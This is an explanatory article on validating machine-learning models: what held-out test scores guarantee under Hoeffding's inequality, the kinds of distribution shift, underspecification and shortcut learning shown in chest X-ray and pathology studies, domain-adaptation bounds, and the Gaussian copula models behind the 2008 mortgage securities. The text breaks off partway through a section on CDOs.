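# Validation and out-of-distribution testing: catching models that fail in conditions missing from their training data

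## What a held-out test measures

A predictive model takes a description of a case and predicts something unknown about it, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a borrower will default. Most such models now come from machine learning, in which a program adjusts the model until it fits a collection of past cases with recorded answers. To find out how often a model will be wrong before relying on it, people usually test it on cases that were not used to adjust it. Model validation is the broader work of checking that a model is fit for its intended use. It includes out-of-distribution testing, which means testing the model on cases that differ in some stated way from the ones it learned from.

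Developers normally take their test cases from the same source as their training cases, so a condition missing from the source is also missing from the test, and a good score doesn't show how the model will perform under it. The X-ray model may be used at a hospital with different scanners, a flood model may be used for a storm bigger than any in the archive, and the models behind the mortgage securities of 2008 were used during a national fall in house prices. In such cases, the test score can be accurate for the conditions it covers and still be no help with the new ones.

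### Training, tuning and test sets

Machine learning rests on splitting data into a training set and a test set, which Hardt (2025) calls "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In practice, developers often split the data three ways. For example, they might randomly assign 80,000 of 100,000 X-rays with known diagnoses to the training set, 10,000 to a tuning set and 10,000 to the test set. The program uses the training set to fit the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. Developers use the tuning set to compare versions of the model and to choose settings that fitting doesn't determine, such as the size of a neural network or when to stop training. They don't use the test set until those choices are final, and the model's score on it is the held-out score.

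Keeping the test set separate from the training and tuning sets guards against memorising. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a model can reach perfect accuracy on its training cases by storing every answer and looking it up. Such a model may do no better than random guessing on a new case. Tuning sets have a milder form of the same problem. If developers try 200 versions and keep the one with the best tuning score, part of that version's lead is due to luck.

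When data are scarce, as in brain imaging, researchers often use K-fold cross-validation. They split the data into K parts, train K times, testing each time on a different part left out of training, and average the K scores. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) warns against treating those scores as K independent experiments, because the training sets overlap, and shows that raising K need not add evidence. Cross-validation also takes its training and test data from the same source, so it is no better than one random split for testing conditions outside that source.

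"Validation" means different things to AI developers and medical device regulators. Developers usually call the tuning set the "validation set", and European law follows a similar usage. The EU's AI Act defines "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its settings, and "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use, according to the device regulations quoted by WCG, a clinical-research company. The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), acknowledges that the AI community applies the word to data curation and model tuning, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports.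 A model can therefore score excellently on a validation set without anybody having validated it in the FDA's sense. "Tuning set" is a less ambiguous name for the developers' data.

### What the score guarantees

Statisticians describe a source of data by a probability distribution, P: the pattern of cases the source produces and how often each kind occurs. Each case is a pair (x, y), where x is the input (the X-ray) and y the right answer (pneumonia or not). A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model f under P is its expected loss on a case drawn at random from P:

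R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from P

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the long-run error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Nobody can compute R(f) directly, because nobody has the whole of P. The test set supplies an estimate, the average loss over its n cases:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The estimate assumes that the test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution P and that one case gives no information about the next. For the estimate to hold in use, future cases must also come from P. Ten X-rays of one patient are not independent, so they provide less evidence than X-rays of ten different patients. Moving the model to another hospital may change P.

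Under that assumption an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the estimate can stray. For a model fixed before the test, and any margin of error ε,

Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 allows a 5% chance of a larger miss and gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases this is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A model that gets 97% of 10,000 random test cases right thus has an accuracy under P within about 1.4 percentage points of 97%, at 95% confidence. Developers can also solve for n to find how large a test they need. Halving the margin at the same confidence level takes four times as many cases. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses this method to get 185 cases for a margin of ten points at 95% confidence, and 26,492 for a margin of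 one point at 99%.

Other textbook figures for the same test differ slightly. Gorriz gives a one-sided version of the inequality, which covers only the risk that the model is worse than its score and lowers the margin for 10,000 cases to 1.2 points. Dive into Deep Learning also uses the normal approximation, which gives a margin of one point for 10,000 cases even when the model is wrong half the time, where chance variation is greatest. For a model that is right 97% of the time, the approximation gives about 0.34 points either way. Hoeffding's figure is more cautious because the inequality holds for every possible P and needs no approximation.

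Developers can easily break the requirement that the model be fixed before the test. If they score 20 candidate models on one test set, each score could mislead by chance, and a standard correction widens the margin of error for a 10,000-case test set from 1.4 points to 1.8. If they then design a twenty-first model using those scores, that correction no longer works, because the test set has influenced the model. Theorists call this adaptive overfitting. It seems to have done less harm than the theory allows. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 survey papers by Liao, Taori and colleagues, reports little or no overfitting on several popular benchmarks after as much as a decade of reuse, though most of the studies behind that finding concern classification.

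A larger n narrows the margin of error, but the result still applies only to accuracy under P. Testing a model on a million random X-rays from one hospital would estimate its accuracy there to within 0.14 percentage points, but would not measure its accuracy at the next hospital. *A New Application of Hoeffding's Inequality Can Give Traders Early Warning* (2025), which applies the inequality to financial markets, states that the observations must come from a stationary distribution, meaning one that does not change over time. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) write in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that a held-out test provides no guarantees about a model's behaviour in deployment.

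P is also the distribution of the data as collected, which may not match any real population. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted to build a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had blood samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. A random held-out test would have correctly confirmed the near-perfect score, because the held-out samples would have had the same mix of older patients and young students, but no clinic would see that mix.

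### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Without some assumption about the form of that difference, nothing useful can be concluded about how the model will perform in use. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a shift in which the photographs stay the same but the correct labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could detect this change from the photographs, and no training on the old labels could prepare a model for it. Textbooks therefore classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes and which part stays fixed.

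In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. This happens when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks different from the training photographs.

Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each outcome, p(x | y), stays fixed. The usual example is a disease that becomes more or less common while its symptoms remain the same. Such a shift can slightly raise a test's accuracy while making the positive results that doctors act on much less reliable. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of sick people and 95% of healthy ones, and its developers evaluated it on a sample in which half the people were sick. Its accuracy was 92.5%, and about 95% of its positive results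 were right. In a population where 1% are sick, its accuracy rises to just under 95%, but only about 15% of its positive results are right.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome, p(y | x). For example, when diagnostic criteria for mental illness are revised, the correct label for the same patient notes can change. The inputs may look exactly as they did before, so a developer needs new labels to detect the shift.

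Shifts can also be sorted by whether they occur over time, between places or between groups of people, as the University of Pennsylvania course notes *Distribution Shift* point out. Any of these changes can involve any of the three types of shift. For example, moving to a new hospital may bring different scanners, sicker patients and a different rule for recording pneumonia all at once.

### Rare conditions and absent ones

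A standard repair for covariate shift is to reweight the data. If a kind of case makes up 1% of the data but 10% of use, developers count each such case ten times and scale down the others to match. The weight is the frequency in use divided by the frequency in the data. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the method requires every kind of case in use to have had some nonzero chance of appearing in training. Otherwise, the formula divides by zero, and there is no case to weight. The same chapter mentions a face detector that worked well on all its benchmarks but failed on close-ups of faces that filled the whole image. The training set had no such pictures, so reweighting could not have supplied them.

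A model's accuracy can fall modestly or severely under conditions missing from its training data. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained six image classifiers to tell men from women in photographs of faces, deliberately using only people with black or blond hair. Average accuracy was 97.85% on the same-source test and 87.81% on people with brown or gray hair. In a similar test with handwritten digits in four colours, average accuracy fell from 93.88% to 37.90% on the colours missing from training. Colour is irrelevant to the right answer in both tasks, and the same-source scores, both above 90%, were little help in predicting that one drop would be more than five times the other.

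Rare and absent conditions affect a held-out test differently. For example, a camera system that decides whether there is a pedestrian in the road might be right 97% of the time in the familiar conditions of its training data, but 50% of the time at night. Its developers run a held-out test on 10,000 random images.

Suppose first that the data contain no night images. The model scores 97% on the test, give or take chance variation, which is correct for the source of the images. If 20% of driving is at night, where the model's accuracy is 50%, its accuracy in use is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 50% = 87.6%. The error rate is then 12.4% instead of 3%, and about four in five errors occur at night. Testing on a million images from the same source would still give 97%, with a narrower margin of error.

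If night images make up 0.5% of the data, or 50 of the 10,000, the test score falls by 0.005 × (97 − 50) = 0.235 points, to about 96.8%. Chance alone can move the score by 0.34 points, so nobody would notice the drop from the total. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute this to weighting all cases equally, which makes a test least sensitive to failures on uncommon ones. They add that such a test also counts all errors equally, although misidentifying a can in the street does far less harm than misidentifying a pedestrian.

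But a developer who scores the 50 night images separately will find about 25 mistakes, where 1 or 2 would be normal. With only 50 images, the night accuracy is uncertain by about 14 points either way, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 97% to 50%. The developer can also reweight the test to match actual use. Night is 20% of use but 0.5% of the data, so each night image counts 40 times, and the reweighted accuracy is 87.6%, with a margin of roughly three points. Both methods require a record of which images were taken at night. Without it, the night failures stay mixed in with about 300 ordinary errors.

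A rare condition can be missing from a test set by chance. One that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a random test set of 10,000. The risk is greater with small samples, and Gorriz points out that splitting them into folds can leave a rare sub-population out of a training split entirely. Collecting more data from the same source fixes these chance omissions, but it won't add night scenes if the fleet recorded only by day.

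In the version with no night images, the developers would know only the 97% score. We know the 50% figure only because the example assumes it. Another model with the same score might be right 95% of the time at night, and the developers could not tell from their test that it was better.

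## Why models with equal test scores behave differently in new conditions

Training data often fit more than one rule. If two rules give the same answer on every case the data source produces, a held-out test from that source can't show which one a model has learned. The difference appears only on cases where the rules give different answers.

Suppose a program has to tell handwritten ones from sevens, and in every training picture the ones are red and the sevens are green. Model A uses only shape and model B uses only colour. Both score 100% on the training pictures and on a held-out test with the same colours. If somebody then swaps the colours, A still scores 100% and B scores 0%.

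Chance can decide which model the developers get. Suppose the shape x₁, the colour x₂ and the right answer y are each coded as +1 or −1, and x₁ = x₂ = y in all the training data. A simple model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training adjusts the two weights until the output equals y. Since the features are equal, the output is (w₁ + w₂)y, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights and repeatedly nudges each one in the direction that reduces the error. Both weights always get the same nudge because the features are equal, so the gap between them never changes. Weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4, while weights that start at 0.1 and 0.3 end at 0.4 and 0.6. After the colours are swapped, x₂ = −y and the output is (w₁ − w₂)y. If the output's sign is taken as the answer, the first model gets every picture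 right and the second gets every picture wrong.

A million more pictures with the same colours would not change this. If one picture in 1,000 had the wrong colour, training would eventually push the model towards shape, but about 1,000 times more slowly than it fitted the other pictures. A developer who stopped training early would see a held-out score of 99.9%.

Colour is a shortcut in this example, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Hu and colleagues ran a realistic version with five image classifiers, using training data in which the colour of handwritten digits was tied to their labels. Average accuracy was 97.64% on test data from the same source, but fell to 0.28%, far worse than guessing, when the pairing of colours and labels was changed. All five networks had learned to classify digits by colour, probably because it is easier to learn than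 shape.

### Retraining one model many times

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did the founding study of this problem, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave differently in new conditions. To test for this, they trained the same model several times on the same data, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which is the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then gave every copy a stress test, which probes behaviour under a chosen difficult condition.

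D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Growth of 10% a day fits β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 equally well. If nearly everybody is susceptible at the start, the first pair implies a peak with about 0.4% of the population infected at once, and the second a peak of about 30%. When they fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

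In image recognition, they trained a standard network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also made 30 versions of a bigger network, Big Transfer, from one copy pretrained on 300 million images. They stress-tested the models on ImageNet test photographs with heavy artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across runs, both in percentage points.

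| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | Big Transfer (30 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary held-out test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Researchers in 2020 already knew that average accuracy dropped in new conditions, but the wide variation between training runs was a new finding. On pixelated images, most ResNet-50 runs would score between about 15% and 24%, although their ordinary test scores were almost identical and didn't reliably predict which runs would do well on the damaged images. Pretraining on far more data raised accuracy on all the tests but didn't remove this variation.

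The language experiments used BERT, a text model from 2018. The team pretrained it five times with different random seeds, then adapted each copy to each task 20 times, giving 100 models per task. On the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models differed in how far they relied on stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between their gender associations for professions and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Some of the variation came from the pretraining seed, which people who download a pretrained model can't change.

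The team also tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the health records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the main accuracy measure. Then they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that don't bear directly on the diagnosis. Those details partly reflect hospital routine, since staff order extra tests for patients who worry them. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Even when two versions differed only in their seed, the altered records changed their decisions at mostly different times and for different patients.

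The evidence from medical images is weaker. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on 287 photographs from a camera type missing from training than on the ordinary test. A statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). For a skin-condition model, the variation within one skin type looked systematic (p = 0.03), but the researchers call that analysis exploratory. However, changing only the seed probably understates the problem, because developers make many other arbitrary choices, such as how fast the weights change during training.

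### When the best model needs the shortcut

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call a structural failure, in which using a shortcut makes a model more accurate on the training data. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous, sometimes using information that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate possible model for those photographs would have to use the ink. But a clinic that wants a diagnosis from the model won't have marked the lesion yet.

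Suppose some of the coloured digits are so badly written that shape gives the right answer only 90% of the time, while colour gives it 97% of the time. A model that ignores colour now scores at least seven points lower on the held-out test than one that relies on it, and a developer who picks the highest score will reject it. In the original version, where both rules scored 100%, a model that ignored colour tied for the highest score, and the developer had no reason to prefer it.

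In a structural conflict, developers have to change the data or the goal. They can collect photographs without ink, or use data from several places where the shortcut works differently, but the old held-out score will probably fall. With underspecification, they need another criterion for choosing among models with equal held-out scores, such as a stress test or a constraint on what information the model may use, and the held-out score does not have to fall. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from the kidney model's inputs and got the same held-out performance. They also warn against relying on the common practice of averaging many retrained models, since the average may include models that use the shortcut.

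Retraining the model with different random seeds helps to tell the two problems apart. If copies with equal held-out scores behave differently in stress tests, the procedure is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way, a structural conflict is likely but not certain. Hu and colleagues' five networks all relied on colour, although a network that used only shape could have matched their scores. A training method can favour the easier rule every time, in which case changing the seed won't produce a network that uses the other one.

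### The X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The best-known medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network. The researchers trained neural networks on Mount Sinai and NIH images and kept all the Indiana images for testing.

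They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). A model trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out data from those hospitals and 0.815 on data from Indiana. But when the team scored the two hospitals separately, the same model got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

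The combined score was higher than either of its parts because a model could raise it by recognising the hospital. The combined AUROC compares pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. Judging by the pneumonia rates, the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH in nearly three-quarters of those pairs. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these right without any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule, and it scored 0.861.

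A network trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable scans taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed between the departments, so even a model meant for a single hospital could have used differences between the scanners to predict pneumonia.

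To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates made the model rely on which hospital a patient came from, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the model scored 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the combined score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This was a structural conflict, because knowing the hospital improved predictions on the combined data when the rates differed, but relying on it made predictions worse in Indiana.

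The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of those patients had pneumonia. The confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap, and the models trained on a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is also a poor measure of lost skill, since 0.815 is higher than the joint model's score within either training hospital. The score fell mostly because 0.931 overstated how well the model could read an X-ray. The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled pneumonia, and the researchers could not separate all of these causes.

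### Larger and more broadly trained models

Zech's networks were small by current standards, and each was trained on data from at most two hospitals. Many medical developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Pathology has several, trained on tissue images from many hospitals.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that, in tests of ten models, the hospital an image came from could be predicted from the models' internal representations more accurately than the type of cancer. A summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, puts the accuracy of predicting the hospital at 93% to 99% for all but one model. The information about the hospital also affected diagnoses. When classifiers built on these models got a cancer type wrong,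 it tended to be because the image resembled images of another type from the same hospital.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended the work to 20 models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025) and found that none was fully robust. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. One model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples, according to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*'s summary of the results (a rank correlation of 0.692, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Correcting for differences in staining and between hospitals did not eliminate the drop in performance.

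Other results are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours. Several performed fairly well with new stains and scanners, especially after developers added a few slides with varied staining to the training set. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with older networks. The foundation models were consistently more robust, but mid-sized ones matched or outperformed larger ones.

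The largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 models that match everyday pictures with text. In the hardest test, models had to classify cars as urban or country types when the cars were pasted onto backgrounds and beside objects that might not match, such as a city car next to a cow. Each model's score was its accuracy on its worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with this worst-group score. For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.41.

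Larger models improved mainly on pictures where the background and the object agreed with the car, which suggests that some of their advantage came from using context. In matched comparisons where only size changed, the bigger model's worst-group score was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, so this is not good evidence that size does harm. Models trained on carefully filtered data did better. Those trained on one curated set averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size, but the two averages cover different groups of models, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. The biggest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest general-purpose models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 misleading patterns found in real images, and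 even the strongest model often followed the pattern.

Developers can also try to remove a known shortcut directly, though this sometimes makes the model worse in other ways. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits a chest X-ray to add one disease. Training a model on the edited images removed most of the shortcuts the researchers tested for, but because each edit added a single finding, the model began to under-report a disease when another was present. On images from other hospitals, it still did worse than models trained on much larger groups of patients. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026), a small study of chest X-ray models with incomplete records, found that the method that removed the most information about an image's origin also reduced diagnostic performance the most. More varied data seems to help more than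 a bigger network, though neither has yet eliminated shortcuts.

### What theory can promise

Theorists have asked when a low error in one setting guarantees a low error in another. The standard answer for yes-or-no classifiers comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution in use the target, T. For every model h in a given family of models,

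ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates in the source and the target. The distance term, ½d(S, T), is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint model, h*, which is the model in the family that minimizes this sum.

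The bound follows from three steps. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate is at most ½d higher than the disagreement rate in the source. In the source, the two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors.

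The bound holds for the coloured digits but is not useful. Both models have a source error of 0, and λ is 0 because the shape rule is perfect in both settings. The shape and colour rules always agree in the source and always disagree in the target, so ½d is 1. The upper bound on each model's target error is therefore 100%. The actual target error is 0% for model A and 100% for model B.

Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of distance without labels, by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the estimate is zero. If it never makes a mistake, half the distance is 1 and the theory guarantees nothing. Zech's hospital detector came close to that, misidentifying only 12 of the 22,062 NIH images and 2 of the 8,388 from Mount Sinai, which puts half the distance between those hospitals at about 0.999. Yet the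 pneumonia model trained at NIH had an AUROC of 0.695 at Mount Sinai, down only modestly from 0.750 at NIH. When the distance is this large, the theory can't rule out a severe loss of performance, but the actual loss may be small.

Estimating λ is harder, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that it usually takes at least some labelled data from the target. If λ is large, no model in the family does well in both settings, so training on the source alone can't produce one that does. Developers who have no cases from a future condition can't even estimate the distance, so for them the bound mostly serves as a list of what they would need to know.

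### When reweighting has nothing to weight

Reweighting the training data gets less reliable as a condition becomes rarer. In the earlier camera example, each night image counted 40 times, so the 10,000 images carried about as much information as 1,160 equally weighted ones. (The standard formula for this number is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.) If there were only 5 night images, each would count 400 times and the equivalent number would fall to about 125. An odd feature shared by those five images could then dominate the training.

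With no night images, developers can only change the weights of the daytime ones, which doesn't help. Training with weights means minimising w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on training case i and wᵢ is its weight. For the ones and sevens, the shape model and the colour model both have zero loss on every training picture, so both totals are zero whatever the weights, and reweighting gives a developer no reason to choose the shape model. D'Amour and colleagues trace underspecification to the same problem, that some combinations of features have no chance of appearing in the data. Statisticians call this a lack of positivity.

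The same limit applies to estimating the error in use. In the camera example, daytime driving contributes 2.4 percentage points of error. Without night images, night driving could add anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so the overall error could be between 2.4% and 22.4%. Only night images, or outside knowledge of how the model behaves in the dark, can narrow that range.

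## The 2008 mortgage formula

The models behind the mortgage securities of 2008 had a gap in their data much like the missing night images. Their records of risky American home loans began in the late 1990s and came almost entirely from a period of rising house prices. Prices then fell across the country. Journalists put much of the blame on one equation, the Gaussian copula, but researchers who later studied the episode think it played a smaller part. They also found that some bank analysts had estimated the losses from a fall in house prices quite accurately in 2005.

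### Pools and tranches

In securitisation, a lender sells its mortgages to a bank, which pools thousands of them and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The bank usually divides these claims into ranked groups called tranches. Each tranche takes losses only after any tranches below it have lost all their value.

In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) explain the effect with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and issues two tranches that each pay up to $1. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 10% × 10% = 1% of the time and the junior one 19%. If the defaults are perfectly correlated, the bonds always default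 together, and the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, so it is no safer than a single bond.

For cases in between, let p be each bond's chance of default and c the correlation between the two defaults. The chance that both default is p² + c·p(1 − p), which is 3.7% when p = 10% and c = 0.3. The default rate of single bonds gives no information about c, so an analyst who knew that rate exactly could still not know whether the senior tranche's risk was nearer 1% or 10%.

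When defaults have low correlation, larger pools put a larger share of the money in tranches that look safe. Adding a third independent bond produces tranches that fail 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% of the time, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than the bonds. Rating agencies, which grade debts by their risk of default, gave their top grade, AAA, to roughly 60% of such products worldwide, according to 2007 Fitch figures that Coval and colleagues cite. Less than 1% of corporate bonds had that grade.

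### The Gaussian copula

To rate a tranche, an agency needs to know the chance that many loans in the pool will default together. The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek worked out a way to calculate this between 1987 and 1991, while modelling pools of bank loans (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013, *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*). His model covered a single period and gave the number of defaults but not their timing.

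David X. Li's *On Default Correlation* (2000) added the timing of defaults by treating a company's default like a person's death and asking how long the company will survive. It starts with a separate survival curve for each company, which Li preferred to derive from current market prices rather than from the agencies' historical records. A copula is a function that joins such curves into one joint distribution. Actuaries had used copulas to price pensions for married couples, since one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying. Li points out that the separate curves don't determine the joint distribution, so the modeller has to choose a copula. The Gaussian copula, based on correlated bell curves, was familiar, easy to compute and already implicit in CreditMetrics, J.P. Morgan's software for measuring credit risk.

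The simplest version has one shared factor. Suppose a pool contains a very large number of equal loans, each with the same chance p of default. Give each borrower i a score for financial health:

Xᵢ = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·εᵢ

M stands for something that affects everybody, such as the state of the economy, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. M and the εᵢ are all independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots give Xᵢ the same distribution and make ρ the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. Φ(z) is the chance that a variable with this distribution is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A borrower defaults if their score is below Φ⁻¹(p), which is −1.645 when p is 5%.

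For a given value of M, only the borrowers' own luck remains, and they default independently with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) / √(1−ρ))

In a very large pool the luck averages out, so this is also the share of loans that default. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.3, the share is about 2.5% in an average economy (M = 0) and about 26% in a bad one (M = −2). The share exceeds some level x when M is low enough, and rearranging the expression gives the chance of that:

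P(share > x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)

This is Vasicek's large-pool formula, although the popular account used Li's name for the whole family of models. The table gives the formula's results for a tranche that fails if more than 20% of the loans default, and for a safer one that fails only if more than half do.

| Chance of default per loan | Tranche fails if defaults exceed | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
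| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20% | 0.01% | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| 15% | 20% | 17% | 27% | 26% |
| 5% | 50% | under 0.001% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| 15% | 50% | under 0.001% | 2.9% | 9.0% |

In the top row, the average number of defaults is the same in every column. Raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.3 still makes the tranche about 380 times as likely to fail. Tripling the default rate also does great damage, and at ρ = 0.3 it matters more than doubling the correlation. (More correlation doesn't always add risk. In the second row the threshold is close to the average of 15%, and at perfect correlation the chance of failure would fall to 15%.)

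The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the underlying scores, not between the defaults. When p is 5%, a ρ of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.10 between defaults, so published correlations can't be compared without checking which kind they are.

The model also shows why a huge set of loan records can contain little information about the long-run default rate. If M = 1, a good period but not a rare one, only 0.4% of the loans default, although the long-run rate is 5%. A bank with a million loans from that period would measure the 0.4% almost exactly. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't guarantee the same precision for the long-run rate, because the borrowers all shared one economy, so their defaults weren't independent and the records contain only one observation of M.

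### Securities built from other securities' tranches

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of bonds or loans that a bank has divided into tranches. Banks also built CDOs out of the tranches of earlier securities. In Coval and colleagues' two-bond example, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time, more often than either original bond. If a bank pools two such tranches from independent pairs of bonds and slices them again, the new senior tranche fails only when both fail, or 3.6% of the time, so it looks much safer than the tranches it was made from.

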